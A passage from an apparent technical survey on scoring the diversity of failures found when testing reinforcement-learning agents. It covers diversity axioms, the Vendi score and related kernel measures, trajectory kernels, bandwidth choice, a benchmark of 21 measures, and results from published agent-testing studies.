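score = Σₖ max over subsets K of size k (product of dᵢⱼ over pairs in K)

Any product that includes both copies of a duplicate is zero. The set 0, 0, 1, 1 therefore scores 1, because only the pairs contribute. The evenly spaced set 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 scores higher, at 1.24, with 1 from the pairs, 0.222 from the triples and 0.016 from the full set.

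For each distance threshold t, IntegralMaxClique finds the largest subset whose members are all at least t apart and adds up the distances between its members. If several subsets are equally large, it uses the one with the highest total. It then integrates the totals over t. The four-point sets score 1 and 1.78.

Both scores are NP-hard to compute. Mironov and Prokhorenkova think the scores could still be practical for small sets, such as 100 recommendations, but have not tested this. They leave open whether any score that meets the axioms is feasible to compute for large sets.

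Dowden (2018), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, had already built scores with similar properties for distances that obey the triangle inequality. Dowden's axioms also require that adding a new item raises the score and adding a duplicate leaves it unchanged. One of these scores adds the harmonic mean of a set's pairwise distances to the highest score of any subset with one item fewer. Points at 0 and 1 on a line score 1, and adding a point at 0.5 raises the score to 1.6. Computing the score directly from the definition means checking every subset, and a set of 20 failures has about a million.

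Dowden also found that a score can satisfy these axioms and still give odd results. Three items at equal distances of 1 score 2, while three items on a line with distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 score higher, at 2.32, even though two of them are close together. A natural rule that rewards even spacing fixes this for three items, but a stronger version for larger sets contradicts the other axioms.

### Geometric Kernel Diversity

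A partial answer to Mironov and Prokhorenkova's open question appeared in October 2026. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, treat each failure as a point in space and place a hump with a volume of 1 over it. The hump is highest at the failure itself and slopes down in all directions. The score is the total volume the humps cover, counting any overlap once:

GKD = ∫ φ(distance from z to the nearest failure) dz

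Here z runs over every position in the space, and φ gives the height of a hump at a given distance from its centre. A duplicate failure adds no volume because its hump coincides with an existing one. A distinct failure always adds some volume, and one far from all the others adds almost 1. The score therefore lies between 1 and the number of distinct failures.

For the version of φ that Ban and colleagues recommend, two failures at distance r score

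1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²)

where σ sets the width of the humps. Two identical failures score 1, two failures 2σ apart score 1.71, and two failures 10σ apart score 1.98.

For failures on a line, the formula adds one such term for each gap Δ between neighbours:

GKD = 1 + Σ Δ / √(Δ² + 4σ²)

With σ = 0.25, the sets from the first examples score as follows:

| Set | GKD |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1.89 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.89 |
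| 0, 0.5, 1 | 2.41 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 2.66 |

The copies do not change the score, and the new failure at 0.5 raises it. But the score depends on σ, which the tester still has to choose. With σ = 5, both four-point sets score 1.10, and with σ = 0.01 they score 2.00 and 3.99.

Ban and colleagues prove that the score meets all three axioms if the distances are Euclidean, meaning that points in ordinary flat space could have exactly those distances. Euclidean distances between scaled parameters, behaviour descriptors or embeddings satisfy this condition, but edit distances often don't. For example, changing one zero in the event list 0, 0, 0 to a 6 gives three possible lists, each one edit from the original and two edits from each other. In flat space, the original would have to lie exactly halfway between every two changed lists, which is impossible for three different points. Manhattan distances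 can produce the same conflict. Whether the score meets all three axioms for distances in general remains an open question.

Exact computation is fast in up to three dimensions. In higher dimensions, Ban and colleagues estimate the score by sampling. A program picks a random point inside a random hump, then keeps picking humps at random until one contains that point. The average number of picks equals the score. If three failures are identical, one pick is always enough, and if they are very far apart, it takes about three. For 291 crashes, getting within 5% of the true score with 95% probability takes about 3.6 million picks, which a computer can easily handle.

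The sampled estimate does not meet the axioms, and random error can hide small differences. One of the paper's tests starts with the set 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and moves the last point to 0.25. The mean distance falls from 0.33 to 0.29, although the set has gained a distinct point. GKD rises as it should, but the axioms guarantee only the direction of a change, not its size. With σ = 1, the rise is from 1.243 to 1.248, far less than a 5% sampling error.

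Ban and colleagues do not claim that their score outperforms others in any particular application, and they did not test it on agent failures. They disclose that generative AI tools contributed to the proofs, which they checked themselves. The result is promising, but it would be sensible to wait for independent checks before relying on it.

### What the axioms leave out

The axioms of Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare only sets of equal size, so they don't determine how the score should change when a search finds one more failure. Xie and colleagues cover this case by requiring that adding items never lowers the score, and that two sets combined never score more than the sum of their separate scores. In their comparison, only the largest-subset count met both requirements and also scored two distant items at least as high as two close ones. *Selecting a Maximum Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset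 in General Metric Spaces Is NP-hard* (2026) describes similar axioms for measuring biodiversity, where adding a genuinely new species must raise the score.

GKD also rises with every distinct failure, but near-copies on a line add little. With σ = 0.25, a hundred failures between 0 and 0.1 score at most 1.2. With many parameters, GKD can stop discounting near-copies. Two failures that differ randomly in 20 irrelevant parameters are typically 1.83 apart, which gives a score of 1.96, almost the same as two completely different failures.

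The axioms also take the distances as given, and monotonicity requires the score to reflect any surface variation in them. Take three of the crosswalk failures with the same fault, L1, L2 and L4, and three with different faults, L1, R and S. Scale the start speed and the pedestrian's speed as before, and count a different side as 1. The Euclidean distances are:

| Set | Distances | Faults |
|---|---|---|
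| L1, L2, L4 | 0.45, 1.00, 1.10 | 1 |
| L1, R, S | 0, 0.22, 0.22 | 3 |

Every distance in the set with one fault is larger than every distance in the set with three. Any score that meets the monotonicity axiom must therefore rate the set with one fault as more diverse. Adding a parameter for whether there is a car ahead would separate R from the others.

A perfect count of faults would itself fail monotonicity. If the car in L4 started faster but still crashed because it braked late, L4 would move farther from L1, but the number of faults would stay the same. The axioms describe how spread out the failures are, which matches the number of faults only to the extent that the distance separates failures by cause.

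## The Vendi score and other kernel-based scores

Ecologists have a counting problem much like the tester's. A forest with 100 trees of each of four species has four species, and so does a forest with 397 oaks and one tree of each of three other species, but most people would call the oak forest far less diverse. Ecologists therefore often report an effective number of species,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

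where pᵢ is the share of trees that belong to species i. The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares. The evenly mixed forest has an effective number of 4, and the oak forest 1.05.

The formula would also work for faults if the tester knew which fault caused each failure. Late braking caused four of the six crosswalk failures, and the other two faults caused one each. The shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the effective number of faults is 2.38. This is below 3 because the shares are unequal.

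### From similarities to an effective number

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, replaced the species labels with similarities. Their score takes four steps:

1. Fill an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair of failures, with 1 on the diagonal.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n.
4. Compute exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), counting 0 ln 0 as 0.

An eigenvalue of K/n is a number λ that satisfies (K/n)v = λv for some list of weights v, not all zero. Suppose two crosswalk failures have a similarity of 1 if they share a fault and 0 if they don't. K then has a block of ones for L1 to L4 and a single 1 each for R and S. Multiplying K/6 by the weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) gives the same list times 4/6, so 4/6 is an eigenvalue. The weights (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) each give an eigenvalue of 1/6. The remaining three eigenvalues are 0 and come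 from weights that sum to 0 within the block, such as (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The nonzero eigenvalues equal the shares of the three faults, so the Vendi score is also 2.38. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) prove in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* that this holds for every set in which any two items are either identical or completely dissimilar.

Similarities have an advantage over labels because they can also lie between 0 and 1. For two failures with similarity k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. The pair counts as 1.22 failures at k = 0.9 and as 1.75 at k = 0.5.

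The Vendi score keeps growing as the number of faults grows, while the mean pairwise distance levels off. If similarity is 1 between failures with the same fault and 0 between failures with different faults, going from ten equally common faults to twenty raises the Vendi score from 10 to 20, but raises the mean distance only from about 0.90 to 0.95.

The Vendi score also depends on how features combine. Suppose each failure has two features, the side the pedestrian comes from and the lighting, and each matching feature adds 0.5 to the similarity. One set has two failures from the left at noon and two from the right at dusk. Another has one failure for each of the four combinations. The mean dissimilarity is 0.67 in both sets, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second, so it describes the variety in the data better. If neither feature is related to the fault, though, the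 extra 0.83 reflects only surface variation.

### The six failures with imperfect similarities

Real kernels rarely give a similarity of exactly 1 to two failures with the same fault. Suppose that differences in speed and direction lower the similarity between any two late-braking failures to 0.5, while failures with different faults stay at 0. The eigenvalues become 2.5/6 once, 0.5/6 three times and 1/6 twice, and the score rises from 2.38 to 4.87 even though the tester has found no new fault.

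At a within-fault similarity of 0.9, the score is 3.00, which matches the true number of faults only by coincidence. The uneven shares lower the score, the surface variation raises it, and at 0.9 the two effects cancel.

Exact copies have the opposite effect. If the search returns ten more copies of a late-braking failure and the kernel is perfect, the shares become 14/16, 1/16 and 1/16, and the score falls from 2.38 to 1.59, even though the tester has still found all three faults. Removing exact copies before computing the score prevents this, but near-copies that survive the filter will have much the same effect.

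Surface variation inflates the Vendi score more in large sets. If a single fault caused 291 crashes, the average number MDPFuzz found in CARLA, and every pair of crashes had a similarity of 0.9, the score would be 2.43. If every pair's similarity were 0.5 instead, because each crash had details unrelated to those of the others, the score would be 33.7. Reading that score as the effective number of faults would overstate the true number, one, by a factor of more than 30.

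### Why some kernels give negative eigenvalues

The logarithm in the formula requires eigenvalues that are not negative. A kernel guarantees this if it is positive semidefinite, meaning that

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0

for every set of failures and every choice of weights a. An equivalent condition is that each failure could have a vector such that the inner product of any two vectors equals the similarity of the two failures. The eigenvalues of K/n always sum to 1, because its n diagonal entries are each 1/n. If none of them is negative, they behave like shares.

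Time warping has no such guarantee. The sequences x = 0, 1, 1, 2, y = 0, 1, 2, 2 and z = 0, 2, 2, 2, which break the triangle inequality, are also a counterexample here. The time-warping distance is 0 between x and y, 1 between y and z, and 2 between x and z. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ = 1 turns these into similarities of 1, 0.61 and 0.14. If the similarities were inner products of vectors of length 1, then x and y would have the same vector, and z would have to be equally similar to both. Since it isn't, no such vectors exist, and K/3 has a negative eigenvalue (its eigenvalues are 0.74, 0.29 and −0.04).

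The logarithm of −0.04 is not a real number, but a program that drops the negative eigenvalue without a warning will still print a plausible score, so the smallest eigenvalue is worth checking. The tester can set small negative eigenvalues to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. This changes the similarities, so a different kernel would be better if the negative eigenvalues are large.

A Gaussian kernel is positive semidefinite at every bandwidth if the distances are Euclidean. That covers Euclidean distances between scaled parameters, descriptors, embeddings and resampled trajectories. For Manhattan distances, the kernel exp(−d/s) is positive semidefinite at every positive scale s. The Fréchet, Hausdorff and edit distances have no general guarantee, so a program that runs correctly at one bandwidth can fail at another. For example, a Gaussian kernel using edit distance on the event list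 0, 0, 0 and the three lists that replace one of its zeros with a 6 is positive semidefinite for bandwidths σ up to about 1.2, but has a negative eigenvalue for any larger σ.

Sums and products of positive semidefinite kernels are also positive semidefinite, so a tester can average one kernel for the course of the run with another for the outcome and still compute a valid Vendi score.

### Kernels for whole trajectories

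The global alignment kernel keeps the flexible matching of time warping but adds up all the permitted matchings instead of choosing the best one:

k(x, y) = Σ over matchings (product of κ(xᵢ, yⱼ) over matched steps)

Here κ is a similarity between single steps. The result is positive semidefinite if κ/(1 + κ) is. For example, κ = g/(2 − g) works when g is a Gaussian kernel, because κ/(1 + κ) is then g/2. Dividing k(x, y) by √(k(x, x) · k(y, y)) makes every run's similarity to itself 1.

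The three short runs from the section on trajectories show how the kernel behaves. In P = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 the car stops at 4, in Q = 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 it stops there one step later, and in R = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 it doesn't stop. Let κ be 1 for equal positions and 0 otherwise, which also meets the condition. P and Q have only one matching without a mismatch. Each has three such matchings with itself, because the repeated 4 in P and the repeated 0 in Q can each be paired in three ways. The similarity of P and Q is therefore 1/√(3 × 3) = 0.33. Every matching of P and R has a mismatch, so their similarity is 0.

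As with time warping, the delayed copy is closer to P than R is, but pauses can now make two copies of a run look unrelated. If the car stands at 4 for one step in one log and for ten steps in another, the time-warping distance between the logs is 0. But the longer log can be aligned with itself in 1,462,563 ways and the shorter log in only one, so their normalised similarity is 0.0008. A less strict κ reduces this effect, but the tester should still trim standstills to equal length first, unless the standstill is part of the failure.

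Signature kernels avoid matching. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compare robot demonstrations of different lengths. The signature of a trajectory is an infinite list of numbers, grouped into levels. The first level holds the net change in each variable, the second holds integrals over pairs of variables, and so on. The kernel is the inner product of two such lists, so it is positive semidefinite. In practice, people either cut the list off after a few levels or use a shortcut that computes the kernel without writing the list out.

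For a single variable, the first two levels depend only on the net change Δ, and the list is (1, Δ, Δ²/2). P and Q both give (1, 4, 8), and R gives (1, 5, 12.5). With time added as a second variable, the list also depends on the area between the position curve and the time axis, so P and Q give different lists.

| Variables in the signature | Similarity of P and Q | Similarity of P and R |
|---|---|---|
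| Position | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Position and time | 0.966 | 0.979 |

The signature of position alone ignores how fast the car moves along its path, so a late reaction does not change it. If time is included, the delayed copy is further from P than the run that never stops. As with time warping, the tester has to decide whether a delay matters. All four similarities are close to 1, so any set of such runs would score only slightly above 1. Rescaling the variables, or applying a Gaussian kernel to the signatures, can spread the similarities out.

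Because signatures use only changes in position, the same crash 50 metres further along the road gets the same signature.

Sirigiri and colleagues tested whether the entropy of a set of demonstrations, whose exponential is the Vendi score, predicts how well a robot trained on them performs. The correlation with success rate was between 0.74 and 1.00 across tasks. However, the sets differed in size, and larger sets tend to have higher entropy as well as providing more training data. Comparing sets of equal size is a fairer test, and it gave mixed results. In simulation, sets chosen for high entropy clearly beat random ones on the Can task. At small sizes, they were mostly indistinguishable from random sets on Square and no better on Transport. All the runs were successes, so the study doesn't show whether signatures separate failures by cause.

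### Choosing the bandwidth

Even a valid kernel needs a bandwidth σ, and the tester can get almost any score by changing it. If no two failures are identical, the score approaches n as σ shrinks, because the similarity between each pair of failures approaches 0. As σ grows, the score approaches 1.

For the six crosswalk failures, compared by start speed alone, the Gaussian kernel gives these scores:

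| Bandwidth σ | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.11 |
| 2 m/s | 2.12 |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.75 |

The score never exceeds 2.75 here, because there are only three different start speeds. That is close to the true number of faults, but the groups don't match the faults. L1, L2 and S start at 10 m/s, L3 and R at 12 m/s, and L4 at 14 m/s. Two groups mix different faults, and all three contain a late-braking failure. A score close to the true number of faults is therefore weak evidence that the kernel is good.

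A common shortcut is to set σ to the median distance in the set. This suits many machine-learning tasks, but here it removes the overall scale of the distances from the score. If every distance were a hundred times smaller, σ would shrink by the same factor and the score would not change, so a set of near-copies could score as high as a widely spread one. Testers who compare several searches should fix σ in advance and use it for all of them.

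Diagnosed failures are the best basis for choosing the bandwidth σ. Suppose pairs with the same fault lie up to 1 metre apart in the chosen trajectory distance, and the tester wants their similarity to be at least 0.9. Solving exp(−1/(2σ²)) = 0.9 gives σ = 2.18 metres. Pairs 5 metres apart then have a similarity of 0.07. If pairs with different faults are usually at least that far apart, the score should be fairly close to the effective number of faults. If some of them are closer together than pairs with the same fault, as L1 and S are by start speed, no bandwidth will make them less similar than the same-fault pairs.

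### How much rare failures count

Pasarkar and Dieng extended the score to a family with an order q, which sets how much weight rare items get:

VS_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The sum covers only nonzero eigenvalues. At q = 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit there is the ordinary Vendi score. At q = 0 the score is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and as q goes to infinity it approaches 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

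Small orders appeal to testers because they make the score more sensitive to rare faults. Suppose 99 of 100 failures come from one fault and the last from another, and the kernel gives two failures a similarity of 1 if they share a fault and 0 otherwise. The ordinary score (q = 1) is then 1.06, while the score at q = 0.1 is 1.72. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

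But small orders also give more weight to superficial differences between failures. The table gives the scores for the six crosswalk failures at three levels of similarity between the late-braking failures.

| Order q | Similarity 1 | Similarity 0.9 | Similarity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 2.93 | 5.47 | 5.88 |
| 1 | 2.38 | 3.00 | 4.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.29 | 4 |
| ∞ | 1.5 | 1.62 | 2.4 |

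At q = 0, the Vendi score equals the number of faults if the kernel is perfect, but any imperfection makes it equal the number of failures instead. At q = 0.1 the score is almost as sensitive to imperfections, since lowering the similarity between failures with the same fault from 1 to 0.9 nearly doubles it.

The main text of Pasarkar and Dieng's paper describes small orders as more reliable when members of a class vary slightly, but a figure caption contradicts this, describing infinite order as more resistant to such variation. The six failures support the caption.

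High orders work much better in large sets. The 291 crashes from one fault, with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair, scored 33.7 at q = 1, but they score 3.96 at q = 2 and 1.99 at infinite order. More crashes of the same kind would raise the q = 1 score without limit, while the q = 2 score would stay below 4 and the infinite-order score below 2. However, a rare fault barely changes a high-order score. Computing several orders takes little extra work once the eigenvalues are known, and a large gap between the scores is a reason to look for either rare faults or surface variation.

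### Rényi kernel entropy and determinants

Rényi kernel entropy, usually at order 2, is the logarithm of the Vendi score at q = 2. It needs no eigenvalues, because

VS₂ = n² / Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)²

For the crosswalk failures with a perfect kernel, the 36 squared similarities add up to 18, so the score is 36/18 = 2. It is easy to check by hand, but it can rise when a duplicate replaces a distinct item. In an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, moving one of three points on a circle onto its neighbour raises the entropy from 0.564 to 0.584, and so the effective number from 1.76 to 1.79.

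The determinant of K is the product of its eigenvalues. It is 1 if all failures are unrelated and 0 if any two are identical. With a perfect kernel, the crosswalk set scores 0, and so would six copies of L1. When the similarity between late-braking failures falls to 0.5, the determinant rises to 0.31.

To avoid zeros, people often add a small number ε to each diagonal entry and take the logarithm of the determinant. For the crosswalk set this gives −40.1 with ε = 10⁻⁶ and −19.3 with ε = 10⁻³, so the score depends more on ε than on the failures. *DiscoDemo* (2026), which measures the variety of robot demonstrations, replaced this score with the Vendi score for that reason. Determinants are better suited to choosing a varied subset, where the goal is to exclude near-copies.

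### When moving a failure away lowers the score

The Vendi score can also fall when a failure moves away from all the others, which violates the monotonicity axiom. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example with three points on a circle, compared by cosine similarity. The second point is 0.6 radians from the first, and the third is 1.4 radians beyond the second. Moving the third point another 0.1 radians away from both lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916.

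The score falls because the eigenvalues become less even. The angle between the first and third points grows from 2.0 to 2.1 radians, which brings them closer to pointing in opposite directions. Opposite vectors lie on the same line, and the eigenvalues depend on that line, not on which way along it a vector points. The two nonzero eigenvalues therefore go from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.65 and 0.35, which lowers the entropy.

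A kernel without negative similarities rules out this problem but does not restore monotonicity. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give another example, for the determinant, in which three items have pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 should lower diversity, but the determinant increases from 0.278 to 0.312. The Vendi score of the same items also increases, though only from 2.1836 to 2.1840. Reversals this small matter little when a tester compares two finished sets, but a search that uses the score as a reward could still drift toward less diverse sets.

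The circle example also shows that cosine similarity caps the score when descriptors are short. Each point has two coordinates, so at most two eigenvalues are nonzero, and the score cannot exceed 2 however many points there are. The same cap would apply to the two-number touchdown descriptor for Lunar Lander. Short descriptors therefore need a Gaussian or similar kernel.

### Computing cost and sample size

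Finding the eigenvalues for n failures takes time proportional to n³. For 291 crashes that is about 25 million steps, far fewer than the billions of table entries needed to compare every pair of 400-step runs by global alignment. With tens of thousands of failures, finding the eigenvalues can become the slowest part.

With cosine similarity, if each failure has an embedding of length d, the tester can compute the score from a d × d matrix, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the n × n one. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) reduces windows of animal movement to 50 numbers each and gets the exact score from a 50 × 50 matrix. Gaussian kernels don't allow this shortcut, but the tester can approximate them with finite vectors, or compute the score on a random subset, as Pasarkar and Dieng suggest.

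Sample size affects the score as well as the amount of computation. A set of ten failures can't score more than 10, even if the agent has twenty faults. According to Friedman and Dieng, the error in the estimated entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of failures, so halving the error takes four times as many failures. This assumes independent samples, which a search doesn't produce if it keeps modifying failures it has already found. The score for such a search may converge to the diversity of one small region of possible failures.

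*DiscoDemo* compares sources of robot demonstrations using the same sample size for each. It takes 24 successful runs per source, all from the same starting scene, and averages the Vendi score over 200 random subsets of 20 runs. It leaves actions out of the kernel because replayed runs have nearly constant actions and trained agents do not, a difference that would have dominated the comparison. Any two subsets from the same source share at least 16 runs, so the average will look steady even if the 24 runs are unrepresentative.

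Splitting the failures into separate groups of equal size avoids the overlap. *seqme* (Møller-Larsen, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025), a software library for evaluating designed biological sequences, offers this option and uses the spread between groups to estimate the uncertainty.

The rodent study instead bootstraps its clips, meaning it resamples them with replacement. This is slightly awkward for a diversity score because every resample contains exact copies. The average entropy of the resamples can't exceed that of the original set and is usually lower. Bootstrapping can show roughly how much the score varies, but the average score across resamples is not a good replacement for the original score.

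### Versions for agents

*VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) applies the Vendi score to an agent's skills, the separate behaviours it can learn. The similarity function estimates how much two skills overlap in the space of observations. Eight untrained skills, each represented by five trajectories, overlapped heavily and scored 2.646. After training that pushed the skills apart, eight skills scored 7.617.

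Lintunen also used the score as a reward for an agent moving around a two-dimensional square, and its behaviour closely followed the choice of kernel. When the kernel used cosine similarity between the skills' average positions, the skills spread out at different angles around the origin. When it used a measure of the difference between their position distributions, the skills moved away from one another. When it compared only how widely each skill ranged, the skills came to differ in that range.

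A failure search with a Vendi reward would probably behave the same way. If the kernel compares where pedestrians walk, the search would return pedestrians on many different paths, whatever the car does. VendiRL is a proof of concept in a very simple environment, and it trains an agent to vary its behaviour instead of searching for the agent's failures.

The Temporal Vendi Score accounts for the order of states when comparing trajectories, which many similarity functions don't. *Beyond Reward Maximization*, which Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, lists as a 2026 conference poster, tests the score in simple environments where the researchers controlled how many ways there were to solve a problem. This is a good way to test a diversity score. According to the abstract, the score ranked the agents' diversity more reliably than standard baselines and also worked in a high-dimensional environment.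 The abstract gives neither the kernel nor any figures, so a tester can't yet tell how the score would treat a delay or a long uneventful lead-in.

### A benchmark of 21 measures

Agent studies rarely compare diversity scores with one another. The broadest comparison comes from Su and colleagues, who tested 21 measures on sets of vectors in a benchmark called EmbDivBench, published in October 2026. They separated three things that people mean by diversity:

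| Component | What changed between the sets |
|---|---|
| Variety | the number of categories, from 10 to 50 |
| Balance | how evenly the items were spread over 50 categories |
| Disparity | how many broader groups the 50 categories came from, from 10 to 50 |

For each component they built five sets of 10,000 items, from least to most diverse, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. They ran the test on simulated clusters of points and on sentences from Wikipedia articles on different topics, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

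A tester who wants to count faults cares mainly about variety. Balance, such as whether late braking caused half of the failures or nearly all of them, depends at least as much on the search as on the agent. No measure in the benchmark responded to one component alone. The Vendi score responded to all three, so ten extra copies of one failure lowered it.

On the simulated data, the Vendi score ordered the sets perfectly for every component, at each of the five vector lengths tested. Sentences were harder. These are the average rank correlations with the true order, where 1 is perfect, for the best measure in each of the benchmark's four families:

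| Measure | Average correlation on sentences |
|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | 0.85 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Vendi score | 0.77 |

Cluster Inertia sorts the items into 200 clusters and adds up their squared distances from the cluster centres. The mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its average correlation on sentences was about half as high, which is the main reason Su and colleagues advise against it. Some of the errors may come from the data, since 17.9% of the 750 sentences that one of the researchers checked were not about their assigned topic.

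Su and colleagues recommend Graph Entropy first and the Vendi score second when no single component of diversity matters most. When variety matters most, they recommend the mean nearest-neighbour distance and the length of the minimum spanning tree. But all their sets were the same size, and the last two scores can be misleading when sizes differ.

Graph Entropy is a poor choice for failures because it ignores the scale of the distances. For each item, it divides the distances to the other items by their sum and computes the entropy of the results. The score is the sum of these entropies. Six near-copies of one crash, each 0.001 from all the others, score 9.66, the same as six completely different crashes at equal distances from each other. The six crosswalk failures, with a distance of 0 within a fault and 1 between faults, score only 5.99. Sets of near-copies never arise with Wikipedia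 sentences on dozens of topics, but they do when a search keeps finding the same crash.

When Su and colleagues repeated the sentence test with embeddings from a model trained to represent writing style, the measures could no longer detect how many topics the sentences covered. An encoder for driving failures that responds mainly to lighting would cause the same problem.

The benchmark tested sentences, and it is unknown whether its ranking of measures would hold for agent trajectories. It also computed the Vendi score with cosine similarity, which has no bandwidth to choose. A tester who uses a Gaussian kernel must choose one, and a bad choice could easily matter more than the differences between the leading measures.

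## What the metrics reported in tests of reinforcement learning agents

Several studies have scored the failures of trained agents with more than one metric, and the metrics often give conflicting results. The number of faults in the agents was unknown in all of these studies, so the conflicts can only be explained by looking at how each metric works.

### More behaviours, closer final states

Mazouni and colleagues tested three agents. One lands the craft in Lunar Lander, one walks a two-legged robot over obstacles in Bipedal Walker, and one drives a taxi around a grid map to pick up and deliver a passenger. They ran 5,000 tests per agent with each search method and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

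The failures were scored in two ways. Behaviour-grid coverage divided the space of a two-number behaviour descriptor into a grid of 50 by 50 cells and counted the cells that held at least one failure. The other score averaged the distances from each failure's final state to its three nearest neighbours.

Two of the methods, Novelty Search and MAP-Elites, seek variety. MAP-Elites keeps the lowest-reward run it has found in each grid cell and makes small changes to these runs to produce new tests. The table compares some of the results with random testing:

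| Agent and method | Failures | Cells with a failure | Distance between failure states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites | up to 206% more | 189% more | up to 30% less |
| Lunar Lander, Novelty Search | up to 152% more | 138% more | up to 30% less |
| Lunar Lander, MDPFuzz | similar | similar | about 10% more |
| Bipedal Walker, Novelty Search | 56% more | similar | within 11% |
| Taxi, MDPFuzz | 27% fewer | similar | up to 50% more |

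On Lunar Lander, the two scores give opposite results. Mazouni and colleagues attribute this to varied landings followed by a collision with the same edge of the landscape.

MAP-Elites' failure states may also have been closer together than those from random testing because it found about three times as many failures. The researchers did not test this explanation, which is inferred from the published figures. Nearest-neighbour distances shrink as a set grows, roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n points spread over d dimensions. Tripling the number of points in the same region therefore cuts the distances by about 13% in eight dimensions and 42% in two.

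The final Lunar Lander states probably vary in far fewer than eight independent ways, even though each state has eight numbers, because the tests varied only the two components of the initial force on the craft and the simulations were deterministic. Eight independent ways would suggest the smaller cut, but with about three, the extra failures alone would produce the whole 30% drop. The drop is therefore weak evidence for the shared edge, which remains possible. Comparing random subsets with equal numbers of failures would help to separate the two explanations.

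Grid coverage also depends on the number of failures, but it improves as the number grows. If 50 failures fall at random over 2,500 cells, they occupy 49.5 cells on average, while 150 failures occupy 145.6. That is 194% more, close to the 189% that MAP-Elites achieved, although the failures are no more varied. So a search that only finds more failures can do better on coverage and worse on the other score.

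The number of failures in a set only partly explains the differences in the metrics. In the Taxi tests, having 27% fewer failures would raise the distances by only about 17% in two dimensions, well short of the 50% observed. On Bipedal Walker, Novelty Search found 56% more failures without filling noticeably more cells, so many of its extra failures probably repeated known behaviours.

The grid also favours MAP-Elites because MAP-Elites uses it to guide its search. The final states are a more independent check because neither method's search was guided by how spread out they were.

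The choice of descriptors also affected how many failures the search found. Mazouni and colleagues repeated the Bipedal Walker tests with four pairs of descriptors. Depending on the pair, Novelty Search found from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. The number of cells with a failure still differed little between the methods.

### Cluster coverage and cluster entropy

A grid needs a descriptor with only a few numbers, because each added number multiplies the number of cells. Clustering can handle whole scenarios and trajectories. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* introduced a tool called INDAGO and a method for scoring the failures it finds. Several later studies adopted this scoring method.

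INDAGO trains a classifier on the agent's training runs to predict which scenarios will make the agent fail, then searches for scenarios with a high predicted chance of failure. The study tested it on three agents. One parks a car, one keeps a humanoid robot upright, and one drives a car along a track.

To score the failures, the researchers pooled those from all the search methods and sorted them with k-means, once by scenario (input diversity) and once by trajectory (output diversity). The trajectories were the car's positions over time or the height of the robot. With k clusters and a share pᵢ of a method's failures in cluster i, the two scores are:

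coverage = (clusters with at least one of the method's failures) / k

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

Suppose there are four clusters and a method's ten failures fall into them as 7, 1, 1 and 1. The coverage is 100% and the entropy is 68%. If all ten fall into one cluster, the coverage is 25% and the entropy is 0%. A cluster with one failure adds as much to coverage as a cluster with seven, so coverage suits a search for rare faults. Entropy also increases when the failures are spread more evenly across the clusters.

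These are the averages for three of the methods. Sampling generates many random scenarios and runs the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. The other two are versions of INDAGO that start from failures the agent had during training and change the parameters that most influence the prediction.

| Agent | Method | Failures | Input entropy | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Sampling | 13 | 0% | 23% |
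| Parking | Hill climbing | 13 | 93% | 59% |
| Parking | Genetic algorithm | 27 | 2% | 29% |
| Humanoid | Sampling | 1 | 13% | 0% |
| Humanoid | Hill climbing | 3 | 56% | 54% |
| Humanoid | Genetic algorithm | 4 | 25% | 44% |
| Driving | Sampling | 5 | 55% | 38% |
| Driving | Hill climbing | 11 | 84% | 87% |
| Driving | Genetic algorithm | 42 | 98% | 13% |

Averaged over the agents, hill climbing's failures were 78% more diverse than sampling's by input and 74% more diverse by output. The parking result is the fairest comparison because both methods found 13 failures. For the humanoid, sampling found only one failure on average, and a single failure always has an entropy of zero.

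### When inputs and trajectories disagree

The genetic algorithm's driving failures have almost the highest possible input entropy and a very low output entropy, so they happened on many different tracks, but almost all of their trajectories counted as alike. If there were two clusters, for example, a 25–17 split of the 42 failures would give an entropy of 97%, and a 41–1 split would give 16%. For the parking failures from the same method, the input entropy (2%) is lower than the output entropy (29%).

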